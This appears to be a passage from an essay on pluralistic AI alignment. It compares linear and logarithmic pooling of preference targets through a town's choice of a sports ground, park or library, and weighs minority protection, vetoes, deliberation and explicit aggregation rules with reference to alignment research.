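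### One decision that binds everyone

The logarithmic pool has the stronger case when everyone must live with the same result. People can't draw again or ask for their own version of a building, so it matters more whether those who didn't choose an option can tolerate it. With two equal groups, the logarithmic pool makes the park the most likely result, while the linear pool gives an 82 per cent chance of a building that half the town ranks last.

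This argument is weaker with a 90/10 split. If the agent can't use a lottery, it builds the sports ground under either pool, and the minority gets nothing. If it can, the linear pool gives the library nearly a 10 per cent chance and the logarithmic pool gives it less than 4 per cent. Supporters of proportional chances can fairly object that the logarithmic pool finds a compromise only when the groups are close enough in size.

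The average reward across all residents is 2.94 under the logarithmic pool and 2.83 under the linear pool, which could be a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool. But by the same standard, choosing the sports ground with certainty is better still, with an average of 3.32. If options are judged by average reward, a large majority will usually win.

A designer who wants to protect the minority on a single decision needs a rule that gives extra weight to the people who fare worst. Sorensen and colleagues describe one for a "jury" of people who each assign a response a utility u_i:

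W_α = [(1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

This is the power mean again, applied to utilities instead of probabilities. At α = 0 it is the plain average, and as α grows without limit, it depends only on the worst-off person's utility. In the 90/10 town, the sports ground scores 3.32 at α = 0 and the park scores 2.20. The sports ground's score falls as α rises because the minority gets zero utility from it, and the park scores higher once α passes about 0.8.

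The result depends on setting everyone's least favourite building at zero, and someone has to choose α. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes a way to postpone choosing α. The method produces a small set of policies for people to compare, and for each of a wide range of such rules, at least one policy in the set comes close to the best result. The council could compare a plan for a sports ground with a plan for a park without first agreeing on a number for its aversion to inequality.

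Compromise also draws criticism unrelated to shares. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule, which standard training on human comparisons resembles, also favours options that no group strongly opposes. The classic complaint is that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. This matters more for stories or recommendations, where people who dislike one can choose another, than for deciding how to use the only vacant site in town.

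### Outcomes that some people cannot accept

Multiplication has its clearest advantage when an outcome is intolerable to some of the people affected. Suppose the minority in the 90/10 town live beside the site and would have to leave their homes if it became a sports ground, so they move their 0.02 for the sports ground to the library. The linear pool lowers the sports ground's probability only from 0.722 to 0.72, while the logarithmic pool lowers it from 0.726 to zero and gives the park 0.86.

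In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a moral argument for some vetoes. They suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over a language model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, however many users would enjoy it. They base this on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which asks whether a person could reasonably reject an arrangement. They also mention giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly when people disagree about harm. In the town, that rule would choose the park even if the minority were a single household.

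The usual reply is that vetoes let a few people hold up everyone else. The logarithmic pool is especially open to this criticism because it treats the neighbours' zero the same as one from a resident who simply finds football dull, or who reports a zero strategically. Scanlon's test depends on the reasons for an objection, which a probability doesn't include. The veto also requires an exact zero. If the neighbours instead gave the sports ground a probability of one in a million, its pooled probability would be about 50 per cent.

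Handling such objections before pooling is safer. The council could hear the neighbours' reasons and, if it accepts them, remove the sports ground from the list for everybody. The choice of pooling rule then matters much less. Once each person's target is rescaled, the park gets 83 per cent under the linear pool and 86 per cent under the logarithmic pool.

### Whether procedure should come before any formula

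Some critics would extend this reasoning to the whole disagreement and let deliberation, rights and agreed procedures settle it. Tan and colleagues argue that combined preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. Stated preferences can mean different things. For example, a person may enjoy copied stories and still think copying them is wrong. Comparing how strongly two people feel requires a moral justification that utility theory does not supply. A single system that optimised everybody's preferences would also concentrate a great deal of power. Tan and colleagues would instead have many systems, each following standards that suit its role and that the people affected negotiate and agree on.

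In the town, the residents would meet, hear the neighbours' case and agree on a plan, and the agent would carry it out. Deliberation can also change the targets, which no pooling rule can do. The neighbours might drop their objection if the plan included a noise barrier and an early closing time. Pooling the targets submitted before the meeting would treat the conflict as fixed when the residents might be able to resolve it.

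The main reply is that aggregation is hard to avoid. Halpern and colleagues point out that when developers train one model on conflicting judgments, the training combines them by some rule, even if nobody chose it. A written list of principles has the same problem, because people disagree about what belongs on it, and someone must decide what to do when two principles conflict. On this view, if developers don't choose a formula, the training method determines one, and it may raise the majority's share to the tenth power.

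Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, argues that the aggregation should therefore be explicit, so that people can audit, debate and change it. In her system, a language model proposes several decisions, a jury of reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Each reward model represents one person's preferences, and new ones can be added without retraining the whole system. Her demonstration used simulated people with moral outlooks from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Changing the jury's make-up or the voting rule could substantially change the decision. This supports making the rule public, but it also supports the critics, because whoever selects the jury and the rule has much of the power over the decision.

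The reply shows that a group needs some rule for the disagreement that remains after discussion, but not that the rule should pool target distributions, since the council could take a vote. Tan and colleagues themselves accept aggregation rules as parts of a larger decision procedure, provided that designers treat stated preferences as information about the things that matter and judge the rules by how well they serve those things. A pooling rule could have that limited role. The council would decide who counts, which outcomes are unacceptable and what the residents' numbers mean, and the residents would revise their targets after discussion. The rule would then balance only the wishes that still conflict.
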